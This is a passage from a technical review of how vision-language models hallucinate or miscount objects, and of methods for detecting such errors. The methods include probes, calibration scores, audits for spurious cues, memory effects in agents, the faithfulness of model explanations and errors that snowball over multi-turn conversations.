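The sum was correct for up to 120 stones, so the error did not arise in the encoder. The model could also judge whether a board and a line of text contained the same number of items. For 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The wrong counts tended to be 49, the largest number it had learned for images, or small numbers such as 5 and 6. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the quantity but cannot connect it to the number word.

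Within the trained range, hiding between one and five of the tokens that the probe had marked as stones lowered the model's answer by exactly that number. The small model therefore counted using the information that the probe found.

They repeated only part of this on a full-sized model, Qwen3-VL-32B, with smaller boards and up to 20 black stones. The probe could read the stones with more than 99% accuracy through the first 40 layers of the language model. The sum from the probe was off by less than 0.1 on average, while the model's answers became unreliable above about five stones. But the researchers did this addition themselves, so Qwen3-VL might represent where each stone is and fail to add them up, rather than fail to choose the right word for the total. The experiment on the large model left out the comparison task and the hiding of tokens, so it shows only that the information can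 be read out.

Pang and colleagues also argue that more data alone will not solve the problem. Roboflow measured scores above 90% on practical counting for late-2026 models, which makes this doubtful, though nobody outside the companies that built the models knows how much of the improvement came from data.

The small model also answered perfectly on boards with no black stones. Answering "zero" is evidently not hard for a model that has seen enough examples of it, at least when nothing else in the picture suggests another number.

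### Failing to see and failing to know

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) separates the possible causes of a wrong answer by asking the model further questions. To say which country a photographed palace is in, a model first has to recognise the palace. The researchers test this by asking whether the picture shows that palace and, separately, whether it shows each of three others. If the model recognises the palace but gives the wrong country, they ask again with the palace named in the question. A correct answer then means that the model had the fact but failed to recall it from the picture, while another wrong answer suggests that it lacked the fact.

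Four open models recognised the subject in most cases. Their most common failure was a missing fact, which occurred in 51% to 64% of the questions about plants and animals and about 37% of those about famous people, places, logos and paintings. Naming the subject corrected the answer in a further 13% to 21% of questions.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues call these labels operational, meaning that they record which test a model failed, not why it failed. Naming the palace does change the outcome, which shows that recall from the picture was an obstacle for those questions. The researchers also trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model answered. One probe separated unknown subjects from subjects obscured by poor image quality almost perfectly, but all the poor images, and none of the others, had been artificially damaged, so the probe may have detected only the damage.

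The questions were about facts, not counts. A similar test for the beach would be to ask "Is anyone there?" after the model has answered "two". If it answers no, the encoder must have passed on at least some evidence that the beach is empty.

### What a confidence score should mean

A user who sees a single answer needs to know how far to trust it. Researchers have built many scores to estimate this, and they usually evaluate them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ones give 1.

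The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is about their size. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The usual calibration error weights the difference in each group by the group's share of the answers:

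½ × |70% − 90%| + ½ × |60% − 60%| = 10 percentage points

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong whenever a surfboard appears without a person. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs with surfboards, 900 also had people. If a model reports people in all 1,000 with 90% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but it is wrong on all 100 photographs without people. Its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 for separating right answers from wrong ones, because both get the same score.

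Researchers would therefore need to measure confidence separately for images without the object, and little evidence on this has been published. Zhang shows six questions that three models all answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant region barely changed the probabilities. The errors include denying that a visible object was present and misreading colours. These examples show that models can be nearly certain when they make an obvious mistake, but not how often they are nearly certain when they report something absent.

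### Word probabilities and stated confidence

The score that takes the least compute is the probability the model gave to its own answer. Zhang found that it worked well for LLaVA-NeXT on POPE, with an AUROC of 0.85. This is encouraging because half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, but the figure combines false reports with missed objects.

Longer answers are harder to judge in this way. *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on 1,400 statements taken from two LLaVA models' descriptions of 350 images. Annotators marked 42.9% of the statements as false. Small classifiers trained on summary statistics of the word probabilities, such as their average and spread, reached an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.61. Asking LLaVA whether each statement was correct, and using the probability of "yes", gave 0.63. Using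 PaliGemma for this check instead gave 0.76. Word probabilities are therefore competitive with LLaVA's check of its own statements, as the paper says, but neither method is much better than chance (0.5).

One reason may be that the probability of a word also depends on phrasing. A model may split probability between "people" and "surfers" without being uncertain about whether somebody is there. A one-word count avoids most of this problem.

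Another approach is to ask the model for its confidence. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) prompts models for an answer followed by a percentage, such as 80%. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) tests the calibration of such percentages on POPE, on the grounds that calibration tends to be harder where hallucination is severe. The model generates the percentage word by word, as it does the answer, so surfboards that make "two" more likely could easily make "95%" more likely too.

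### Asking the same thing again

If a model gives different answers to the same question asked in different words, at least one of them is wrong. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, use a similar disagreement, between a model's description of an image and its answers to questions about that description. They have the model describe the image at length, then ask it a short yes-or-no question about each claim. LLaVA-1.5, for example, mentioned a potted plant in a description, then answered no when asked whether there was one.

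A manual check covered 100 short questions per model. When asked whether an object was present, LLaVA-1.5 was right in 94% of its "no" answers and 97% of its "yes" answers. For relations between objects, the figures were 77% for "no" and 74% for "yes". The 100 questions covered three kinds of claim and both answers, so each percentage comes from a small number of cases.

The short question works as a check because it removes one source of error, the preceding words of the description, but it does not remove another, the surfboards.

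Suppose a model is asked in three different wordings whether there are people in each of 100 photographs of empty beaches, and it wrongly reports people in 20 of them under each wording. If the errors were independent, all three answers would be wrong for 0.2³ = 0.8% of the photographs and all three right for 0.8³ = 51.2%, so only about 1.5% of the unanimous answers would be wrong. But if the surfboards cause the error on the same 20 photographs every time, the answers are unanimous for all 100 photographs and wrong for 20 of them, so agreement doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

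Models seem to make mostly the same errors when a question is reworded. When Hosseini and colleagues took a majority vote across wordings, Qwen2-VL's rate of false reports fell only from 9.5% to 8.6%. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen to about 2.5%.

Rewording the question can still expose an error caused by its wording, if the new version no longer suggests that people are in view.

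### Attention to the model's own words

Los Alamos National Laboratory's Prelim Attention Score takes a measurement while the model is writing. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, start from the idea that a model invents objects when it relies on its own earlier words instead of the image. After "a table with plates and", for instance, the word "glasses" is likely whatever the picture shows. For an object mentioned as word k of the output, the score is the attention that goes to the output words before it, averaged over the H attention heads of one layer:

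score = (1/H) × Σ A(k, j), summed over all heads and all earlier output words j

By default, the method uses the language model's first layer. The attention from each word adds up to 1, so attention to earlier output words leaves less for the image or the instructions. A high score means a hallucination is likely.

On descriptions of photographs from COCO and PASCAL VOC, the score reached an average AUROC of 0.85 for three models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. Word probabilities alone reached 0.62. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also measured the image's influence more directly, by comparing the model's prediction with its average prediction for other images. The best version reached 0.82 and required dozens of extra runs for a collection with as many kinds of object as COCO.

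The sum covers more words when an object appears later in the description, so part of the score may reflect position. If models hallucinate more objects towards the end, position alone would predict some of the hallucinations. The result is also a correlation, like the higher attention to counted parts that CounterCount found for correct answers, so it does not show that attention to earlier words caused the hallucinations.

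The score cannot assess a one-word answer such as "two", because there are no earlier output words to measure and the score is always zero. *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), a text from the laboratory, explains that a score closer to zero means a hallucination is less likely. That is reasonable for a long description, but it would make every one-word count look reliable, whether or not it was correct.

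### Classifiers trained on internal states

A classifier can also learn to predict errors from the model's internal vectors. In *EnsemHalDet*, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) trained a separate classifier for every layer and every attention head, then combined up to ten of the best. They tested the method on three open models with two sets of questions about images, using GPT-4o-mini to judge which answers were wrong. Its best versions reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87 on CRAG-MM, the larger set, and 0.76 to 0.86 on MMMU-Pro. An earlier method did better for one model, with 0.89. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, so the scores do not measure how well the method detects invented objects in particular.

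Some warning signs of an error are present inside the model before it writes anything. *HALP* (2026) reports this for eight models, though the internal vectors most useful for detecting these signs differ between models.

For counting, El-Shangiti and colleagues trained error detectors on the same vectors they used for their probes. The detectors scored above 90% (F1) on InternVL2-1B, but that model was wrong on about 73% of the images with mixed colours and shapes, so a detector that always predicted an error would already score about 85%.

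A comparison with word probabilities is more informative. The researchers had InternVL2-1B count again either when its probabilities were spread widely over the possible answers or when the detector predicted an error:

| Generated images | First answer | Counting again when uncertain | Counting again when the detector predicts an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed colours, mixed shapes | 27.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |
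| Mixed colours, one shape | 29.5% | 31.2% | 38.0% |
| One colour, mixed shapes | 22.7% | 29.1% | 38.9% |
| One colour, one shape | 23.9% | 20.5% | 28.6% |

The detector was better on all four sets, so the internal vectors seem to contain signs of error that the answer's probabilities do not. Whether a larger model needs the detector is less clear. In the main experiment, the second prompt told the model that its answer was definitely wrong. The biggest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B, but asking that model again about every image gave a slightly larger gain.

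Detecting an error is also easier than correcting it. With the same prompt, InternVL2-1B corrected only about 8% to 17% of the errors the detectors had found.

An error detector can rely on a spurious cue just as the model does. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect this of the detectors they trained on the vision encoder. Models make more mistakes in crowded images, so the detectors may have learned to recognise crowded images rather than mistakes. Such a detector would probably accept the answer "two" for an empty beach because the scene is simple. Training it on many empty beaches with surfboards might prevent this, but only if someone already suspects that surfboards mislead the model.

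These classifiers also need access to the model's internal vectors, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their users. Predictors trained only on a model's past questions and answers do not need this access.

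## Finding a spurious cue by comparing many answers

Anyone who can question a model and save its answers can look for spurious cues, even without access to its internal vectors. A single wrong answer can have many causes, so it helps to compare many answers and check whether the error is more common when, for example, the picture contains a surfboard.

### An audit of 200 photographs

Suppose an auditor finds, as in the invented example earlier, that a model falsely reports people in 30 of 100 photographs with surfboards and in 5 of 100 without. The spuriosity gap is then 25 percentage points.

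Another 200 photographs would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error estimates how much the gap would vary:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.051, or 5.1 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the gap, from about 15 to 35 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only ten photographs of each kind, and false reports in three of those with surfboards and one of those without, the gap would be 20 points but the interval would run from about −14 to 54, which includes zero. The calculation assumes that the photographs are independent. A hundred frames from one video of one beach would provide little more evidence than a single photograph.

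If surfboards had no effect, the model would have made about 5 false reports in the photographs that contain them, not 30. Surfboards therefore account for roughly 25 of the 30, assuming they never prevent an error, but the auditor can't tell from the audit which 25.

The auditor also needs the answers the model got right. Someone who saved only the mistakes would have 35 photographs here, 30 of them with surfboards. Those photographs alone can't show that surfboards caused the mistakes, because a model whose answers didn't depend on surfboards would produce the same collection if six out of every seven empty photographs contained one.

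An auditor with no particular cue in mind may test dozens. SpurLens's initial list has 32. If none of 32 cues has a real effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The auditor can guard against this simply by looking for cues in one half of the photographs and measuring the gap in the other half.

### A record without correct answers

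The auditor knew that none of the 200 photographs showed people. A company with thousands of saved answers usually doesn't know which of its photographs do. It may find that the model answers "people" more often when a photograph contains a surfboard, but photographs with surfboards are also more likely to show people, so this pattern could appear even if every answer were correct.

Suppose that 90% of the photographs with surfboards really do show people. A model that never makes a mistake reports people in 90% of them. Another model misses the people in 4% of the photographs that have them and falsely reports people in 36% of the empty ones. It also reports people in 90% of the photographs:

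0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.36 = 0.90

Without correct answers to compare against, these totals can't distinguish the two models, however many photographs they cover. Somebody has to label at least a sample of them.

An auditor can use labels to find that false reports are more common in images with surfboards, but the sea or sand in those images could be the cause. Edited images can separate these cues if the auditor allows for changes caused by the editing itself. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* measured the effect of editing with Qwen3.5-9B on 500 images. When the model answered before explaining, removing an object changed its preferred answer in 9.4% of cases, while running the editor without removing anything changed it in 3.6%.

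Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without. If an umbrella had led the model to report rain, for example, they would generate sunny scenes with and without an umbrella. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate on the images with the cue.

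Those 124 cases are about 1% of the original errors, but GPT-4o's screening could have missed many more errors caused by spurious cues. Some of the 124 may also be accidental. If a model were right half the time with or without the cue, its accuracy on ten images would drop by 30 points by chance about 13% of the time, and this would happen in at least one of three independent models about a third of the time. The actual pass rate was 64%, so most of the links are probably real.

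### Searching the web for misleading images

An audit of this kind needs a suspected cue, whereas *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) starts with only the name of an object. It searches billions of web images for groups of pictures that make a model report the object when it is absent. The search covered 380 kinds of object, including the 80 in COCO.

DASH begins in one of two ways. In the text-based version, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might make an AI model report the object, without mentioning the object. For "water cannon", such a scene might include a fireboat.

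The image-based version uses the same descriptions to generate 50 pictures, then adjusts the image generator's input to make each picture more misleading. With p for the VLM's probability of answering "yes" and d for a detector's confidence that the object is present, it minimises

L = −log p − log(1 − d).

If p is 0.9 and d is 0.05, L is about 0.16. Adding the object to the picture might leave p at 0.9 but raise d to 0.9, which would increase L to about 2.4. The search therefore favours pictures that mislead the VLM without showing the object.

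For each description or generated picture, DASH then retrieves the 20 most similar real photographs from the web collection. It keeps a photograph if the VLM answers "yes" and the detector's confidence is very low. It then retrieves 50 more images similar to each one it kept, removes near-duplicates and applies the same two tests. This second search shows whether the model makes the same mistake on a group of similar images or only on a single image. Finally, DASH merges overlapping groups into clusters.

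The program found more than 19,000 clusters, containing about 950,000 images, for three models from 2024 (PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT). These totals combine the results from both versions of the search and all three models, so the same kind of picture can count several times.

The image-based search found more clusters than the text-based search for every model, and some of these clusters would be hard to guess. For "dam", the text-based search found 4 clusters in one LLaVA-NeXT model, all showing waterfalls or other water. The image-based search found 10, including cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet. PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads, perhaps because "leopard beads" exist, although the beads in these pictures had no leopard pattern.

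Augustin and colleagues checked ten of PaliGemma's images for each object by hand. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and its presence was debatable in 7.8%. Among PaliGemma's 137 supposed false reports in the corresponding part of POPE, the figures were 25.5% and 22.6%. But the detector is so strict that it would probably discard an image of a beach with a wetsuit that looks like a person, so DASH can miss errors caused by resemblance.

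Images found for one model often misled others. The table gives the average results for models that played no part in the search.

| Model | False "yes" on the images DASH found | Correct "yes" when the object is present |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP encoder | 60% | 83% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP encoder | 43% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 18% | 85% |
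| Llama 3.2-VL | 11% | 80% |

The two Prismatic models differ only in their vision encoders, so the encoder affects these errors. Part of the difference may come from a general tendency of the CLIP version to answer "yes", since it also recognised more real objects. Making Qwen2-VL's language model ten times larger had almost no effect.

These percentages don't estimate how often a model makes false reports in ordinary use, because DASH deliberately collects misleading pictures. It also doesn't compare each cluster with similar pictures that lack the suspected cue. It shows that pictures of beads can make PaliGemma report a leopard, but not whether the cause is the beads' colour, their shape or something else in the scene.

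The collected images can also be used for training. For each object, Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma to answer "no" on 200 of the misleading images and "yes" on 400 images with the object. Its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on a new test built from DASH images and an equal number of images with the objects. On POPE, its accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, and it also became slightly worse at describing images and answering general questions about them. The training set excluded the test images but may have included similar images from the same clusters, so the gain is weaker evidence of improvement on cues that the search had not found.

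### Finding associations in words

With DASH, people have to work out what the pictures in a cluster have in common. *SPELUNKA* (October 2026), which studies image-search models such as CLIP, produces a list of words instead.

Given a collection of pictures of people, for instance, one program writes a caption for each picture and another extracts items such as "smiling" or "black shirt". After merging words with the same meaning, SPELUNKA has the model under test rank the pictures by how well they match "person". For each item e, it then calculates

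Δ(e) = share of the top-ranked pictures with e − share of all the pictures with e.

To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the method resamples the pictures 1,000 times and keeps an item only if the 95% interval for Δ excludes zero. The main results include only items whose difference is also at least 5 points.

Every picture in the collection shows a person, so a smile should not make a picture a better match for "person". Yet in the top results for "person" from Apple's AIMv2 model, "smiling" was 12.3 points more common than in the whole collection, and "Asian woman" was 18.7 points more common. When the researchers repeated the test on a second collection of faces, 14 of the 15 associations they could compare had the same direction.

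The captioning program makes mistakes too. If it mentions an item in a share α of the pictures that have it and a share β of those that don't, the measured difference is

Δ measured = (α − β) × Δ true.

With α = 80% and β = 10%, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 14, which is smaller but in the right direction. This holds only if α and β are the same for the top-ranked pictures as for the rest. A captioning program could itself wrongly report people in pictures of beaches with surfboards. Suppose half of all pictures and half of the top-ranked ones show people, and the program detects people whenever they are present. Suppose it also wrongly reports people in 30% of the top-ranked pictures without people, which are mostly beaches, and in 5% of all pictures without people. It would then report people in 65% of the top-ranked pictures and 52.5% of all pictures, a difference of 12.5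 points when the true difference is zero.

SPELUNKA has not been shown to work on models that answer questions in words. Many of these models use CLIP-type encoders, but an association in an encoder need not affect the final answer. SPELUNKA's results also come from cases like the top row of the four kinds of image, where the object is always present, so they are not direct evidence about false reports. In the beach example, a researcher could apply the same comparison to photographs without people and check which items are more common where a VLM reports people than where it doesn't.

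Other programs search for kinds of failure instead of individual cues. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, use reinforcement learning to find, without human help, questions that a VLM answers badly. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a program that scores a small VLM's answers and samples more images from the sources where the VLM fails most, while spreading 35% of the sampling weight evenly across the sources. The researchers gave the program a list of suspected weaknesses, and it rewrote every one of them and found others, including hallucinations. Concentrating on failures makes such a search efficient, but the resulting record overstates how often the model fails.

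### Predicting errors from past answers

Researchers can also use a record of answers to train another model to predict which new answers are wrong. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) did this with language models and text questions. Each entry in their record contained a question, a model's full response, the model's name and whether the response was correct. They trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models answering MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as an estimate of the chance that a new response was correct.

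This general predictor was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on a single model's record. For Gemma3-27B's answers, its AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the predictor trained only on Gemma's answers. It was trained on about eight times as many answers as each single-model predictor, so part of the advantage may come from the amount of data. But it also did well on models left out of its training data. For Phi-3-mini, it was 1.3 points more accurate than a predictor trained on that model's own answers.

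The MMLU-trained predictor had more trouble with a new set of questions, the quiz collection TriviaQA. It ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the TriviaQA-trained one. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 3.1 points.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about the same. When the predictors also saw the responses, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the answers.

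Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such tests can hide a model's self-knowledge. The three models they compared were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so anything that predicted one model's success also tended to predict another's. The researchers trained classifiers on each model's internal vectors and then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own vectors now predicted its errors about 5% better than another model's did, but they had no advantage on mathematics.

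Both studies used only text, but *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested 26 open VLMs with images. The probabilities a model assigned to its own answers contained some information about its particular strengths and weaknesses, but using them led to no better decisions than using other models' results. The study compared whole visual abilities, so it does not show whether a model can recognise one false report of people.

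How a model's confidence is measured also matters. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the confidence Qwen2-VL-2B stated in words was no better than chance at detecting its errors. The probability a model assigned to its answer detected errors with an AUROC of up to 0.99 across the two small models tested, but it failed on severely underexposed photographs.

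A text-only predictor would help little with the beach photographs. The question "How many people are there?" and the answer "two" contain no mention of surfboards, so the predictor would give the same probability whether or not the beach was empty. It would need the image, or at least a description of it. *Improving VQA Reliability* (2025) comes closer by training a second VLM on labelled data to judge another VLM's answers about images. But the second VLM may also have learned to associate surfboards with people, and would then accept the wrong answer.

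### When stored experience teaches the shortcut

Developers can let a model consult past answers directly instead of training a predictor. For each new question, Xiao and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B five similar past questions, the responses to them, and whether those responses were correct. Its accuracy in judging Gemma's answers rose from 80.7% to 83.3%, but the smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit.

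Stored experience can also cause errors. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and store notes for later use. In one example, an agent's notes from heating tasks often mention a microwave, so the agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved note mentions one, even if the current task doesn't call for it.

The researchers measured how often agents followed three kinds of spurious pattern. In two of them, a common cause links the note to the correct action, and the data may or may not record that cause. The third arises from selective storage, much as saving only a model's mistakes would mislead an auditor. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with no memory and with four memory systems:

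| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Memory improved the agent's performance on ordinary tasks but made it much more likely to follow spurious patterns. Some increase is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the cases with spurious patterns to mislead the agent through its stored notes, which an agent without memory doesn't have. The tests involved household tasks, science experiments, shopping and long conversations, not photographs.

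To correct this, CAMEL represents each note as a vector and subtracts the average of all notes written in the same situation. This removes what the notes share, such as the type of task, and keeps what is specific to each. When the agent later retrieves notes, CAMEL favours those whose relevance depends least on these shared features. With Llama 4 and G-Memory on ALFWorld, it reduced errors due to unrecorded common causes from 57.6% to 38.3% and raised accuracy on ordinary tasks from 83.4% to 91.0%.

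A VLM that stored its own unchecked answers could have a similar problem. After saving "two people" for several photos of beaches with surfboards but no people, it might retrieve those answers as evidence for the next such photo. Storing the correct answers instead, or at least marking the wrong ones, would make this less likely.

### Questioning the model about its answers

A user might also try to find the cue by asking the model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a multi-turn conversation in which the model actively helps a person understand it. The model would keep track of what the person knows and adapt its explanations accordingly. In one imagined use, researchers change parts of a model's internal processing while asking it to explain the effects, and compare its explanations with what they observe.

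The paper makes a proposal and illustrates it with hypothetical examples, but does not test it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such conversations may miss important behaviour, depend on a cooperative model and are hard to evaluate, because each person's replies change the course of the conversation. The model's earlier answers may also influence its later ones.

A more basic objection is that the model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested this by marking images in ways that pointed to a wrong answer. With marks added to 50 images of coloured shapes about which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had previously answered correctly, the model chose the marked wrong answer 44 times. In 40 of those cases, its explanation did not mention the marks. For example, it might describe a purple shape as red.

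When the researchers also added a misleading text hint, the model mentioned at least one of the cues far more often, but it made 49 errors instead of 44. Only 8 of the 49 explanations mentioned the marks. Asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues did not reliably reduce errors. On 40 of the images, the model acknowledged a cue with every wrong answer, but the number of wrong answers stayed at 39. On a set of recoloured COCO photographs, the same request raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%.

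These cues explicitly suggested an answer, whereas surfboards only make one more likely. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* is closer to the beach example because it removed ordinary objects from images. It tested whether eight VLMs were more likely to mention an object in their explanations when removing it changed their answer probabilities more. The correlation averaged 0.20 and 0.13 on two sets of questions when the models explained before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they explained afterwards. The explanations therefore contain some information about which objects mattered, but not much.

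A model's explanations of its answers can still suggest cues to test. If an explanation gives surfboards as the reason for answering that people are present, an auditor can compare the model's answers on labelled photographs with and without surfboards. Surfboards are worth testing even if the explanation doesn't mention them.

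## Whether earlier turns of a conversation expose the error or reinforce it

A user who gets the answer "two" for the empty beach may then ask what the two people are wearing or whether the model is sure. Either way, the false answer is now part of the input for the model's next answer. Researchers use the term "hallucination snowballing" for errors that a model makes only because it made an earlier one.

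The model chooses the first word of its answer from P(y | v, h, x), where v is the visual tokens, h is the conversation history and x is the new question. Nothing in h marks the earlier answer "two" as a guess. A conversation that mentions two people usually goes on to describe them, so "They are wearing wetsuits" becomes a likely answer.

Suppose the photograph alone would give the model odds of 1 to 4 that there are people on the beach, but the wording of the question led it to answer "two". Suppose too that in the training conversations such an answer was 19 times as likely to appear when there were people as when there were none. With that answer in the conversation, the odds rise to 19 to 4, a chance of about 83%. That rise would be reasonable if the answer came from somebody who had visited the beach, but the model based it on the same photograph and question, so it adds no evidence.

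### Conversations with a planted error

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, had three models describe photographs, then asked about things the models had invented. They considered only the questions that a model could answer correctly when asked alone. When the same questions followed the faulty description, more than 59% of the answers repeated the invention.

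Their larger test, MMHalSnowball, contains 4,973 invented conversations. For each one, ChatGPT took a question about a photograph, wrote a false answer, and composed a detailed description that fitted it. The researchers inserted this description as the tested model's own first reply and then asked the question.

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 71.2% of the questions correctly when they were asked alone and 15.0% after the false description. All the open models lost at least 31 percentage points. The paper reports this as "at least 31%", which understates the relative loss, since even MiniGPT-4, which lost the fewest points, fell from 37.1% to 5.8%. These figures are for prompts that asked for a word or phrase. Without that instruction, the smallest loss among the open models was 20.5 points. GPT-4V lost 8.5 points, and in some replies it pointed out the mistake in the conversation history.

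The length of the conversation history explains little of this. When an irrelevant exchange replaced the false description, LLaVA-1.5-7B still scored 65.4%. However, a long, fluent description written to support one falsehood is probably more persuasive than a one-word answer such as "two". The models tested also all date from 2023.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Residual Visual Decoding, runs the model both with and without the history and blends the scores it gives to each possible next word:

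blended score = α × score(y | v, x) + (1 − α) × score(y | v, h, x)

Take an invented example in which the model gives "zero" a score of 3 and "two" a score of 1 without the conversation history, but scores them 0 and 4 with it. If α, the weight on the history-free scores, is 0.5, the blended scores are 1.5 and 2.5, so the model still answers "two". If α is 0.8, they are 2.4 and 1.6, and it answers "zero". The method sets α for each question by measuring how much the image changes the history-free prediction. If the image makes little difference, the answer is probably in the conversation, so α stays low.

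The remedy raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy after a false description from 15.0% to 32.8%, still less than half its accuracy without the false description. On a test of recalling a detail from the conversation, the model's score fell by 1.3 points and mPLUG-Owl2's by 6.0. The remedy has a more basic limit in the beach example, because if the surfboards caused the first "two", the model will favour "two" even without the conversation history.

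### Six turns and a second look

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 4,992 six-turn conversations and ran 11 models on 2,000 of them. The first two questions are about the objects in the photograph and their details. The third contains a false premise, such as an object that is not there. The fourth refers back to the falsehood with a pronoun such as "it" or "they", and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from it. The sixth turn tells the model to look closely at the image again. GPT-5 graded the answers.

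| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4% | 31.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7% | 34.0% | 51.5% | 13.9% | 5.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 35.0% | 51.0% | 24.3% | 10.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 39.0% | 46.7% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1% | 37.5% | 61.3% | 59.5% | 65.2% | 76.4% |
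| Seed-1.6 | 65.6% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 64.0% | 62.6% | 78.3% |

The collapse in performance that Jiang and colleagues describe in turns 3 to 5 comes mostly in turns 4 and 5, since eight of the 11 models did better on turn 3 than on turn 2. GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 largely avoid the collapse.

The questions also change from turn to turn, so the table does not isolate the effect of the history. A question that asks for a conclusion from a false premise would be hard even at the start of a conversation. The recovery in turn 6 may also be due to the question. Nine models scored higher there than on turn 1, before anything had gone wrong, which suggests that the last question was easier or that its wording hinted at a mistake. The recovery does show that the models could still use the image after five turns.

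Errors also cluster within conversations. Kimi K2.5 answered turns 3, 4 and 5 all correctly in 37.0% of conversations, compared with about 24% if its errors had been independent. Snowballing, in which one error leads to later ones, would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard photographs.

Jiang and colleagues propose a correction, Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification, which feeds visual information back into the model's middle layers when its next word is uncertain. Much like the 2024 method, it also blends in a prediction made without the history, giving it more weight when it conflicts with the prediction made with the history. Their results do not support their claim that the correction greatly flattens the decline. On turn 5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 3.15% to 3.50% and LLaVA-1.5-7B from 0.50% to 0.65%. The largest gain on any turn was about 2 points. Residual Visual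 Decoding did no better, although it had more than doubled LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in the two-turn test.

### The same models with and without their history

Removing the conversation history measures its effect more directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* with CEDI, a program in which GPT-4o interviews a VLM about a photograph. GPT-4o invents a situation, such as a driver looking for a parking space, and adapts its questions to the VLM's answers. Some questions are about absent objects that would suit the scene, and others are worded as if such an object were present.

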